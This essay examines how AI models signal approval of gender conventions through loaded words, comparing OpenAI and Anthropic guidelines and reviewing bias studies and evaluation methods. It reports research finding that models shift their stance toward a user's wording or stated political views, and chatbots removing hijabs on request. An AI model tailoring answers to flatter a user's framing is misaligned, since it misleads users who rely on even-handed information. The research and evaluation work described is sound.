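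OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe updates to the Spec in December 2025 and August 2026 that were largely about teenagers, and a bigger revision followed on 29 October 2026. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), objectivity remains one of the firmer standards. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't assume they want one because it thinks they would like to hear it. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the AI commentator thezvi, reproduces an example in which a user who once said he was a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision, and the model should give him both sides. By the same reasoning, a woman who mentions that she is devout hasn't asked for a devout account of guardianship.

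These documents are better evidence of what the companies want than of what their models write. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI accepts that its current models don't fully reflect the new edition.

Anthropic prefers cultivating a model's judgement to giving it many strict rules, but its standard of honesty covers word choice more directly. *Claude's Constitution* lists "deceptive framing, selective emphasis, misleading implicature" and technically true statements among the ways to deceive someone. A developer who took this seriously would worry about an answer that got every fact about a village right but left the reader thinking all the wives there were content.

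However, the constitution forbids Claude to *try* to create a false impression. A model that writes "modest" because most of its sources do isn't trying to praise the woman or mislead the reader, but the word still conveys approval. OpenAI's rule would prevent this if the model recognised "modest" as subjective, but a model that doesn't can follow both companies' rules and still endorse a convention by accident.

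Anthropic is stricter about vagueness and treats a deliberately noncommittal answer, given to avoid controversy, as a failure of honesty. If a user asks whether a Saudi woman can marry without her father's agreement, an AI that replies "Practices vary and there are many perspectives" is being vague in this way, because she normally can't unless a court steps in.

### The jirga answer

OpenAI illustrates respect for traditions with an example in which a user asks what a jirga is and whether Afghans still use them. Jirgas are councils that settle disputes in parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan. In the answer OpenAI approves of, the model describes a traditional council of elders that applies customary law and is "valued for offering locally trusted, culturally rooted decisions", especially where people have little access to courts. It then mentions criticism of some rulings for "not aligning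 with" national law or human rights, and ends with a clause beginning "yet", saying that many communities still value jirgas "for preserving tradition and social cohesion".

OpenAI contrasts this with a version in which the model calls the jirga a tribal council and recommends that modern courts replace it. That version is judgmental, as OpenAI says, but so is the approved answer. "Trusted", "rooted", "preserving" and "cohesion" are all compliments, and "elders" suggests wisdom as well as age. "Valued" implies approval without identifying who approves, and a family that has just lost its field to a neighbour might not approve. The criticism is much milder than the praise. It uses the phrase "not aligning with", leaves the critics unnamed, and concerns some of the rulings but not the people who make them. The answer also ends with the defenders' view, introduced by "yet".

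The commentator thezvi complains that many of the examples new to the October 2026 edition have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The older jirga example has the same weakness. Its rejected answer is obviously rude, but a model that learned only to avoid rudeness might treat flattery as neutral.

The approved answer doesn't mention women. A local jirga usually consists of men, and a woman with a grievance often needs a male relative to speak for her. Some jirgas have ended a feud over a killing by having the killer's family give a girl in marriage to the victim's family, a practice Afghans call *baad*. This may well lead to social cohesion, but the girl suffers for it. An Afghan law of 2009 made *baad* a crime, and in December 2021 the Taliban's leader issued a decree forbidding the exchange of women to settle disputes, so international human rights bodies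 are not the only ones who object. It would also be wrong to write that women never take part. Women were delegates to the national *loya jirga* that debated a new constitution in 2003, where one of them, Malalai Joya, denounced the warlords in the room.

A more even answer might be:

> A jirga is a council, usually of older men, that settles disputes by custom, mostly among Pashtuns in Afghanistan and Pakistan. Supporters say jirgas are quicker and cheaper than courts and that neighbours accept their decisions. Women seldom sit on local jirgas, and a male relative often speaks for a woman whose case comes up. Some jirgas have settled killings by giving a girl in marriage to the victim's family, a practice that an Afghan law of 2009 and a Taliban decree of 2021 forbade.

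A supporter could reasonably object that the last sentence picks out the worst thing jirgas have done, when most of their work concerns land, water and debts. An assistant with good evidence about how often *baad* happens should include it. But the sentence is true, and a reader deciding whether a jirga would treat her daughter fairly would want to know about *baad*.

### Three rewrites of one sentence

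The original sample sentence was "In this community a modest woman obeys her guardian, and so protects her family's honour." The third rewrite in the table below needs a local word, and because the community is invented, so is the word, *sorva*.

| Method | Rewrite | What the reader learns | What the reader may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral paraphrase | Most families here expect a wife to ask one man, usually her husband, before she travels or takes a job. If she doesn't, relatives tell her off, neighbours visit less often, and her unmarried sisters get fewer offers of marriage. | What the rule is, and what it costs to break it | The words she will hear if she goes there |
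| Quotation with attribution | Most families here call a wife modest if she obeys the man they call her guardian, and say that she protects her family's honour. | That people approve, and who they are | What the wife actually has to do |
| Local word with a gloss | People here praise a wife as *sorva* if she covers her hair, says little in front of strangers, and asks her husband before she travels. Neighbours decide who deserves the word, and some younger wives say that travel has nothing to do with it. | What the word covers, and who disputes it | What happens to a wife who isn't *sorva* |

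An assistant can combine the methods. If it doesn't know why the user is asking, it could give the paraphrase and add, "People who keep this rule call such a wife modest, and think better of her relatives too." The user then knows what happens, which word people use for it and whose approval the word expresses.

### Choosing by purpose

When the assistant does know something about the user's purpose, it can take these steps in order:

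1. If anyone may be in danger, give practical help before describing the convention.
2. If the user needs the exact word, keep it and explain it.
3. If the question assumes a tradition's own standard, answer by that standard and name it.
4. Otherwise, paraphrase, then mention the word once and say who uses it.

An outsider who wants facts normally reaches the fourth step. For example, a midwife in London might ask whose agreement a patient will want. She needs to know that some families expect the husband to decide and may call him the patient's guardian. She also needs to know that this patient may not want him involved, and that English law requires only the patient's consent if she is an adult who can make her own decisions. A paraphrase can explain this clearly. Its main drawback is that it can make a custom sound like a prediction about this patient, so the assistant should suggest asking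 her, preferably alone. If the midwife mentions that the husband answers every question and the patient has bruises, the assistant should first explain how to see her in private and whom to tell.

Believers often ask questions that make sense only within a tradition. A Muslim wife might ask, "May I visit my mother if my husband says no?" She probably knows what obedience is and doesn't want an anthropologist's description of it. Anthropic gives the example of tarot. Claude can explain what a tarot card means without discussing whether tarot works, because the context makes the framework clear and the user can always ask about tarot itself. Similarly, an assistant can tell the wife that many Hanafi jurists allowed a wife to visit her parents weekly even against her husband's wishes, while Hanbali jurists generally let him forbid it. The answer can use the word "obedience", since she and the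 jurists use it.

With this method, the assistant may present one school's ruling as Islam's, which is the danger Gur-Arieh and colleagues had in mind with their "Fatwa Engines". It may also assume that any woman with a Muslim name is asking a religious question. It should choose the framework based on her question rather than her identity. If she asks, "Can he stop me?", she may want to know whether he has the legal right to stop her or whether he can physically do it. If she adds that he hit her the last time she went, the assistant should address her safety before surveying the jurists' views.

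Neutral paraphrase suits translators least, because the judgement is part of what they have to translate. Imagine an asylum interview in which a Turkish woman reports that her brother said she had dirtied his *namus*. Translating this as "My brother disapproved of my behaviour" would remove the accusation and might lose her the case. The interpreter should keep the accusation, and can explain *namus* in a note that is clearly her own. In a novel, a grandmother who calls a girl modest should still be praising her in English. Readers usually understand that characters and witnesses speak for themselves, though some may blame the translator for the judgement. The assistant should be more careful when someone pastes in a message from an uncle and asks what it means. If the message is a threat, the assistant should translate it accurately at once, then immediately warn the user that it reads like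 a threat.

Lawyers need the statute's wording, date and jurisdiction, the legal definition of the term, and a warning when the usual translation misleads. An English judge could easily misunderstand a Saudi woman's "guardian". "Her *wali*, the male relative required by Saudi law to take part in her marriage contract" is longer but prevents the mistake. However, official words sound neutral because they are official, and officials may not enforce the law as written, as the women of Herat have found. If the lawyer's client is about to board a plane to a wedding she has refused, the assistant should start with the remedy. In England and Wales, a family court can make a forced marriage protection order without first notifying her relatives.

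A person who may be in danger from relatives needs help staying safe. If a 16-year-old writes that her father has found her messages to a boy and says she has destroyed the family's honour, explaining what honour means to him wouldn't help her, and it might sound like an excuse. The assistant should find out whether she is safe now and whether anyone else can read her phone, then tell her how to reach the police or a specialist charity, such as Karma Nirvana, which runs a helpline in Britain.

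Ordinary advice for teenagers can be dangerous here. The under-18 principles that OpenAI added in December 2025 encourage the model to involve "parents, guardians and other trusted adults or professionals" when it detects credible risks. The word "trusted" is important here because British guidance on forced marriage tells professionals not to approach the family or try to mediate. Relatives may respond by hurting the victim or taking her abroad. A model that took "guardian" to mean someone who looks after a child might send her back to the man she fears.

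The opposite mistake is to see danger in an ordinary family quarrel. Plenty of teenagers write that their father will kill them if they are late, and an assistant that answered one of them with a helpline number because her surname was Pakistani would deserve her contempt. A short question, such as "Are you afraid he might actually hurt you?", will often settle whether the danger is real, and asking it unnecessarily causes only a moment's embarrassment.

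### When to judge, and where to put the judgement

OpenAI gives genocide and slavery as examples of fundamental human rights violations. Gender conventions are rarely so easy to classify, but some are. An assistant can say that a convention is wrong if it lets a man beat his wife or marry off his daughter against her will. But it has no good reason to offer an opinion on an English bride's choice to take the old vow to obey, unless she asks for one.

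The Saudi marriage rule is a harder case. It binds women who object to it as well as women who approve, but it doesn't authorise violence. The UN committee that monitors the convention on discrimination against women has urged Saudi Arabia to abolish male guardianship. The Saudi government joined that convention in 2000 on condition that Islamic law would prevail wherever the two conflicted. An assistant should report both positions, along with what Saudi women have said on each side. If the user then asks for the assistant's own verdict, it can decline. Anthropic allows Claude to keep its opinions to itself while remaining honest. Claude can therefore say "I'd rather not take a side on this", but not "It all depends on your perspective", because that is a relativist claim even though it sounds modest.

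An assistant that does judge should put the judgement in a sentence of its own. Consider another invented village:

> Some husbands here cane their wives for travelling without permission. National law forbids this, and it is wrong even though most of their neighbours accept it.

A reader who disagrees with the last sentence can still rely on the first two. If the assistant had written about "brutal husbands" and "backward neighbours", that reader would have had to work out which parts were information, and might have rejected the whole report. "National law forbids it" is also a different claim from "It is wrong", because a reader can check the first in a statute and many laws forbid harmless things. When the assistant applies a standard, such as a treaty or a religious teaching, it should name the standard in the same sentence.

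The judgement usually belongs after the facts, because readers who see it first may read everything else as an argument for it. But a user who asks "Is it wrong?" should get an answer before the background. And if the user is one of these wives, the response might reasonably start by telling her that she didn't deserve it.

### Does neutral wording help the powerful?

A Saudi father doesn't need an assistant's support, since the registrar already requires his part in his daughter's marriage contract. Critics of neutral wording argue that calmly describing this rule makes it look natural and leaves his authority intact, when his daughter may need somebody to say that the rule is unjust. OpenAI accepts a version of this argument when it tells its models not to avoid controversial topics, because refusing to discuss one "implicitly endorses the status quo narrative".

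Jillian Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, agree that no system can be completely neutral, because people choose what goes into it and users disagree about what a neutral answer would be. But Fisher and colleagues adopt the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and they describe eight techniques for getting closer to it. In a single answer, for example, a model can refuse to respond, avoid taking a position, set out the reasonable positions, or take one and tell the user it has done so.

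These techniques don't all favour the father equally when applied to the Saudi rule. Refusing to answer suits him best, because he loses nothing if his daughter stays uninformed. Setting out the positions helps her, provided the answer includes what the women who object to the rule lose under it. Fisher and colleagues' main point is that one answer can be more neutral than another without being perfectly neutral. They were writing about politics, but the point also applies to arguments about modesty, many of which take place at home. The critic therefore needs to show that open condemnation would do better than a good description.

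Paraphrasing thick terms often doesn't help people in power, because they tend to use those terms themselves to praise what they do. The Taliban have a ministry for virtue, and the Saudi petition of 2009 said that guardians knew what was best. A paraphrase removes that praise but still reports the arrests. The UN's plain record of arrests in Herat was damaging enough that the Taliban's foreign ministry denied it.

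The reply fails where only the powerful have left a record. For example, even the most careful paraphrase of Campbell's book on the Greek shepherds would leave readers as unsure as Coombe was about what the daughters thought. An assistant can look for accounts by the people burdened by a rule, and say so if it has found only accounts by officials and husbands. It can't supply the missing testimony, and a critic who says that its answer favours the men will sometimes be right.

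### Does open judgement impose outside values?

The opposite objection is that an American company has no right to tell a Turkish grandfather what is wrong with his idea of *namus*. Unlike a visitor, whose lecture would annoy only one family, an assistant can lecture millions of people. Anthropic gives a similar reason for caution about its model's opinions, which is that nudging so many users towards one view could affect a whole society.

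To help decide whose values its models should follow, OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide. *Collective alignment* (2025), its report on the survey, accepts that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone. Respondents largely agreed with the Spec, and OpenAI changed parts of it where they didn't. This is better than asking only its own staff, but a thousand people can't represent every side of every dispute over guardianship. People who agree that a model should condemn violations of human rights can also disagree about whether a husband's veto is one.

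The stronger reply is that the values often aren't foreign. Sisters in Islam argues from the Quran, and the Afghan lawyers who condemned the Taliban's decree on corporal punishment appealed to Islamic teaching. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights isn't simply a Western document either. Saudi Arabia abstained from the vote in 1948, and its objections included the article on equal rights in marriage. But Shaista Ikramullah, a Muslim woman representing the new state of Pakistan, championed the same article as a way to fight child marriage and forced marriage. An assistant that dismissed the article as foreign would be taking the Saudi government's side in a disagreement between Muslims.

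This doesn't justify judging a convention whenever an assistant can find a local critic. Nearly every convention has one, and choosing a critic who agrees with the developer is a way of judging without admitting it. If most women in a village support a rule and three oppose it, the report should make that clear, even if the three have the better argument. There may be places where nobody has publicly objected to beating a disobedient wife. An assistant that calls the beating wrong there is applying an outside standard, and it should say so instead of searching for a local person who agrees.

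## Checking an answer for hidden endorsement

An AI system can apply one community's standard of modesty without using the word "modesty". In tests published on 1 October 2026, the Guardian asked four chatbots to take the hijab off a woman in an AI-generated picture. Young (2026), in *ChatGPT and Grok remove hijabs from images in Guardian chatbot tests*, reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok did so. Google's Gemini refused to change someone's appearance without consent, but it produced a picture of the woman without the hijab when asked to make her look more "western". Anthropic's Claude replied that it had no image-editing feature and wouldn't remove someone's hijab anyway.

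ChatGPT and Grok both refused to remove a dress from an AI-generated woman. Grok explained that taking off a hijab is a "relatively straightforward clothing/hair change", then offered to replace the dress with underwear. ChatGPT said that removing a dress would expose the woman's body, but later accepted that showing the hair of a woman who wears a hijab can violate her privacy or her religious practice.

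These explanations assume that a woman has no right to keep her hair private from strangers. Plenty of people would agree, but a woman who covers her hair in front of unrelated men would not, and the edited picture shows strangers what she hides from them. The companies may still have good reasons to be stricter about dresses. Fake nude pictures are a common form of abuse, and a rule against making them doesn't imply that a hijab is trivial.

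The test was small, and the published accounts don't mention how often the Guardian repeated each request. *AI chatbots remove hijabs from Muslim women’s images, Guardian finds* reports that Gemini complied, along with ChatGPT and Grok, when Arab News made its own attempt, so Gemini's earlier refusal may have been partly luck. The woman in the picture didn't exist, and the chatbots might have treated a photograph of a real person differently. A chatbot's own explanation is also weak evidence of why it behaved as it did. ChatGPT removed a Sikh man's turban and a nun's habit too, which suggests it treats religious dress in general as ordinary clothing. Asking it to remove a sun hat, or to add a headscarf to a bareheaded woman, would have helped show which clothing edits it will and won't make.

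In *AI algorithms have anti-Muslim biases*, Mahwish Moazzam (2026), a doctoral researcher in law at Berkeley, describes uploading photographs of women in hijabs to 25 paid services that generate images and professional portraits. Unlike the Guardian, she hadn't asked for anything to be changed about the women's dress, but 22 services replaced the hijab with invented hair. The other three gave inconsistent results, such as a distorted or partial covering. Her account, a letter to the Pakistani newspaper *Dawn*, doesn't name the services or give the number of photographs. Practice Source's *AI Headshot Apps Removed Her Hijab*, a repost of an article about her work, has slightly different figures. In that version, she tried more than 25 apps over about a year with selfies of her own, and all of them removed her hijab, although two gave mixed results.

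Some of the apps asked Moazzam whether she wanted to keep her glasses, but none asked about her hijab. She suspects that the training data contained too few women like her. If so, probably nobody at these companies decided that professional women should show their hair, but the portraits still follow that standard.

### When the question changes the answer

A customer can see that her hijab is missing, but approval in a written answer is harder to notice, partly because the reader never sees what the assistant would have written if she had worded the question differently.

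*Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on pairs of political questions that differed only in their loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". The questions covered ten topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. On a five-point scale, the answers to the two wordings differed by an average of 0.74 points, each shifted towards the side whose vocabulary the question used. Among the seven models that anyone can download, the change of terms reversed which side the model supported in 16.9 per cent of pairs. The figure for the three closed models was 4.2 per cent, but they varied widely. On multiple-choice questions, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna switched sides in 20.9 per cent of pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in at most 0.9 per cent.

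Building an assumption into the question had a larger effect, averaging 1.14 points. Models also moved towards the views of users who described themselves as liberal or conservative. Their answers to the two groups differed by 0.61 to 1.48 points, depending on the model. A user's race, sex, age and education made little difference.

The topics included abortion and LGBT+ rights but not obedience or women's dress, and all the questions were in English. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues accept that the paired terms aren't exact synonyms. "Is guardianship fair?" and "Is male control fair?" are different questions, so a model that answers them a little differently may just be responding to what the user asked.

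Other studies have varied the country and the language. Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, asked 695 adults in India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States who most often does each of 22 jobs and household tasks in their country. They then asked eight models the same questions. The five general-purpose models' answers were close to the local respondents' answers, with an average correlation of 0.81, where 1 is a perfect match.

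The models did much worse when Kazemi and colleagues asked them to write something. A typical request was for a film or podcast script about a Kenyan person doing one of the 22 tasks, and it did not specify the person's sex. On a rough conversion, the general-purpose models' direct answers implied that men make up 44 per cent of the people doing these tasks, but in the scripts the share was 66 per cent. For cooks, it rose from 16 to 79 per cent.

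Outside the United States, this shift towards men was small and not statistically significant when the request was in English. It was four to six times larger in Hindi and Yoruba and about twice as large in Swahili, but there was no effect in Hausa. A reviewer who changed the country but kept writing in English would therefore have missed most of it. When told not to default to a male protagonist, most of the models wrote about too many women instead, and GPT-5.1's correlation with the local respondents fell from 0.45 to −0.09.

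The respondents came from Facebook advertisements, and only 30 of them were American. The survey asked who does these tasks, not who should, so the results are about stereotypes, which people can hold without approving of them. The results are still a reason to test an assistant's stories as well as its explanations. An assistant might describe modesty neutrally when a user asks about it, then write a bedtime story in which all the happy wives obey their husbands.

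*Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines* (2026) measured how much more emotional women were than men in models' portrayals, across 24 combinations of model and language, and compared this with the gap found among people. The human gap was 0.98 standard deviations in the United States and 0.41 in Korea. When models built mainly around English answered in other languages, their gaps were two to five times the local human figure. A model that applied the American gap everywhere would show a gap in Korean about 2.4 times the human one, so exporting American assumptions could explain the lower end of that range but not the upper end.

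In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models 1,152 invented scenarios in eight languages. The models accepted limits on rights more often in Chinese and Hindi than in English or Romanian. The scenarios covered 24 articles of the Universal Declaration, so the finding isn't specific to women's rights.

*Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025), by contrast, found no overall difference in the political stance of six models across five Western languages, although a few policy issues did differ. The Argument's comparison of answers about gender equality had a similar result. Direct statements of opinion may vary less than stories do, which would fit what Kazemi and colleagues found.

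### Checks a reviewer can run

A reviewer testing one assistant can apply the method behind these studies in an afternoon, by changing one detail of a prompt and seeing how the answer changes. *MIRAGE* (2026), an audit of anti-Muslim bias, uses pairs of prompts that differ only in a single name, identity noun or item of clothing, so that a difference in topic can't explain a difference in the answers. The reviewer should also ask each version several times, because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. A difference between the two versions means little if it is no bigger than the difference between repeated answers to the same version.

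The reviewer can start by replacing the thick term in the question with its critics' word. Suppose husbands in the invented community decide whether their wives may travel and must pay for the household. She asks "How does guardianship work there?" and then "How do men control their wives there?" Before reading the answers, she lists the facts both should contain. Most of them come from the five questions behind the neutral paraphrase, and she should add what the husband owes in return and who in the community disagrees.

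If the first answer mentions the husband's duty to pay but omits the scolding, and the second does the reverse, each could be accurate in every sentence and still be one-sided. The order and emphasis can reasonably follow the question, but the facts on the list belong in both answers. She should also ask a plain version, such as "Do wives there need anyone's permission to travel?", because the two loaded questions may not shift the answer equally. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found that wording from one side moved answers 0.74 points from the baseline, while wording from the other moved them only 0.23.

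Swapping the country is harder, because real countries have different laws and customs. Swapping political leaders is simpler. PBS's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (2026) describes a Meta Oversight Board study that did this and found that Claude would write a pamphlet criticising Donald Trump or King Charles but not Thailand's king or the Saudi crown prince. To test a gender convention this way, the reviewer can supply the facts herself: "In a village in Portugal, most families expect a wife to ask her husband before she takes a job. Explain this custom to a visitor." She then changes "Portugal" to "Pakistan". If Portuguese wives "consult" their husbands and Pakistani wives "submit" to theirs, only the country's name can explain the difference. She still has to read the answers closely, since an assistant that adds a relevant Pakistani law is being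 helpful, not biased.

*Harsher on Male?* (2026) did the same with the sexes, using pairs of first-person accounts of misconduct that differed only in the wrongdoer's sex and the matching role words. The models' answers put more blame on men, used more punitive language about them, and more often explained or excused what women had done. The gap was widest in intimate relationships.

Many gender conventions bind only one sex, so swapping the sexes in a report usually makes it false. "A modest man obeys his guardian" isn't true of the invented community, but a reader who asks why it sounds absurd may notice what "guardian" implied about the woman. A fairer comparison uses something both sexes do. For example, a wife reads her husband's messages because she thinks he is lying, and in the swapped version he reads hers for the same reason. If the assistant calls her "worried" and him "controlling",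 it has judged them by different standards. That may be right if he can also forbid her to leave the house, but then the answer should mention this power.

The reviewer can negate each sentence and look at what is left, because background approval tends to survive a "not". This takes only a few seconds and needs no second answer. "Her brother's permission doesn't protect her" still suggests that she needs protecting, but "Her brother doesn't decide whether she travels" doesn't. The reviewer won't find open praise this way, since negating "Obedience is admirable" removes the praise, and can't find facts that the assistant left out.

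In all of these checks, one person decides what counts as approval, and her own views about modesty may affect her judgment. It is safer to ask both supporters and critics of the convention to rate the same answer.

### A rating exercise with invented numbers

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its assistant seems to approve of the rule that wives must ask before they travel. The numbers in this example are invented.

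Two reviewers, one who supports the rule and one who opposes it, separately read 100 of the assistant's answers and mark those that seem to endorse the rule. Both mark the same 12 answers, and both leave 70 unmarked. The opponent alone marks another 15, and the supporter alone marks another 3. They agree on 82 of the 100 answers.

That sounds better than it is, because two people who leave most answers unmarked will often agree by luck. The critic marked 27 per cent of the answers and the supporter 15 per cent. If they had marked answers at random at those rates, they would have agreed 66 per cent of the time:

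(0.27 × 0.15) + (0.73 × 0.85) = 0.66

A common measure called Cohen's kappa takes this into account. It divides the agreement they achieved beyond chance by the most they could have achieved:

(0.82 − 0.66) ÷ (1 − 0.66) = 0.47

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Because there are only 100 answers, the estimate is uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.25 to 0.69.

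In 15 of the 18 disagreements, the critic sees approval where the supporter sees plain description. This consistency makes the disagreements informative, though researchers often treat a middling kappa as a sign that the instructions were unclear. The 15 answers are a good place to look for words like "protects" and "honour".

The developer then asks 50 supporters and 50 critics to read two answers in random order. One is the original sample sentence, about a modest woman who obeys her guardian, and the other is the longer paraphrase about a wife who asks one particular man. Each reader says whether the writer seems to approve of the rule, disapprove of it, or neither.

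| Answer | Readers | Approves | Neither | Disapproves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original sentence | 50 supporters | 20 | 28 | 2 |
| Original sentence | 50 critics | 41 | 8 | 1 |
| Paraphrase | 50 supporters | 4 | 33 | 13 |
| Paraphrase | 50 critics | 9 | 38 | 3 |

For the original sentence, 82 per cent of critics saw approval, but only 40 per cent of supporters did. The 95 per cent interval for this 42-point gap runs from about 25 to 59, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance in who took part. A developer that had asked only supporters would have learned that most of them found the sentence neutral. But among supporters, 20 saw approval and 2 saw disapproval, so the two groups agree on the direction of the slant.

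The paraphrase does better, since 71 of the 100 readers see neither approval nor disapproval in it. Most of the others see a judgement against their own side. The psychologists Robert Vallone, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper found the same reaction in 1985 when they showed pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students the same television news reports, and each group thought the coverage favoured the other.

Complaints from both sides don't prove that an answer is even-handed. Supporters of the rule may rightly object that the answer lists penalties without mentioning what husbands owe, and critics may rightly object that it leaves out the wives who dislike the rule. The answer then needs both facts. The developer should therefore ask readers what word bothered them or what fact was missing, not whether the answer is "fair", because a supporter may think it fair to praise a good rule. The developer should also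 include women who live under the rule in both groups.

Thirteen of 50 supporters is 26 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 16 to 40 per cent. Halving that uncertainty would take roughly 200 supporters. The readers have also rated only two answers, and adding readers wouldn't fix that. Even if five thousand people agreed about the paraphrase, their ratings wouldn't show how the assistant will write other answers, so a test of the assistant needs many answers as well as many readers.

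### What OpenAI and Anthropic measure

The developers' own evaluations are much larger, but they measure different things. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, including gender roles and parenting. Each topic has five questions, with wording that ranges from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. One question asks why conservatives "weaponize 'family values'". A model called GPT-5 thinking grades the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying the user's slant, presenting political opinions as the assistant's own, covering one side more fully, and refusing without a good reason.

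Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. OpenAI's GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower than their predecessors, the worst of which, o3, scored 0.138. OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT responses show any sign of political bias, partly because people rarely ask politically slanted questions.

The grader sensibly counts it as dismissive to put a user's phrase in scare quotes, so an assistant would lose points for writing "modest" in quotation marks to a user who had used the word sincerely. The test works less well when a user asks a plain question and the answer says a guardian "protects" his wife. That answer doesn't dismiss the user, amplify a slant or refuse anything, so it would lose points only if the grader recognised "protects" as an opinion or as one side's description, and many people wouldn't.

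Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) compares a model's answers to 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The two requests in each pair come from opposing political perspectives. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judges whether the model engaged with both equally well, with similar depth and evidence. It separately scores how often the answers acknowledge opposing views and how often the model refuses. On the main measure, the scores were 97 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 95 for Claude Opus 4.1, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4.

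Comparing two answers can't reveal a judgement they share. Suppose a model writes one essay for male guardianship, arguing that women still need this protection, and one against it, arguing that they no longer do. The essays could be equally long, detailed and persuasive, and earn full marks, even though both assume that guardianship protects women.

Both evaluations also focus on American politics, though OpenAI says early results suggest the five faults it measures are consistent across regions. Neither company claims to have measured all bias. Anthropic says very different measures are possible and might give quite different results.

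A check for hostility would miss most of what "modest" and "guardian" convey, because these words are compliments. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) uses a questionnaire by the psychologists Peter Glick and Susan Fiske that counts some compliments as sexist. It includes statements that many women have "a quality of purity that few men possess" and that men should cherish and protect women. Reading these would help a reviewer notice praise she might otherwise overlook. But she shouldn't treat the questionnaire as neutral, because a defender of guardianship could agree that men should protect women and deny that this is sexist.

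### A model as judge

OpenAI and Anthropic use models as graders because people would take too long to read so many answers. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 4.5 agreed about even-handedness with GPT-5 92 per cent of the time and with Opus 4.1 in 94 per cent of cases. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other 85 per cent of the time.

The six models' scores for even-handedness average about 90 per cent. Two graders who each passed nine pairs in ten at random would agree 82 per cent of the time. If the pairs used for the comparison were similarly mixed, 92 per cent agreement corresponds to a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of only about 0.56.

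Graders can be consistent and still be wrong. Two models that learned from much the same text may both read "modest" as a plain description, and their agreement would then show only that they share a blind spot. People disagree more, but the developer often needs to know when supporters and critics disagree about a word.

Even graders with the same instructions can apply different standards. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs of responses in which one only said that the issue was complex and people disagreed about it, while Claude failed such pairs. An assistant that described guardianship in detail to its defenders but answered its critics with "There are many perspectives" might therefore pass when GPT-5 is the grader and fail when Claude is.

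The choice of model to judge the answers can change a study's main result. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues used three models to score written answers, and the share of pairs in which loaded wording reversed the open-weight models' stance ranged from 7.8 to 20.5 per cent depending on the judge. Members of the research team also rated 200 answers, and the judges' median rating fell on the same side as the human consensus in 80.5 per cent of cases. That level of agreement is good enough to detect a large average shift, but relying on it for a single answer about someone's religion would be risky.

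Models judge better when the question is narrow. Kazemi and colleagues used a small model, GPT-4o-mini, to decide whether the main character in a script was a man or a woman. When two human annotators had both identified the character's sex and agreed, the model matched them 97 per cent of the time.

A developer checking for thick terms could make the task similarly narrow. It could ask the judge to list every word in an answer that praises or blames someone, and the person or group to whom the answer attributes each judgement, rather than ask whether the answer is neutral. Supporters and critics would then check a sample of the lists. The sample should include answers in which the judge found nothing, because a judge that treats "modest" as a plain description will not list it.
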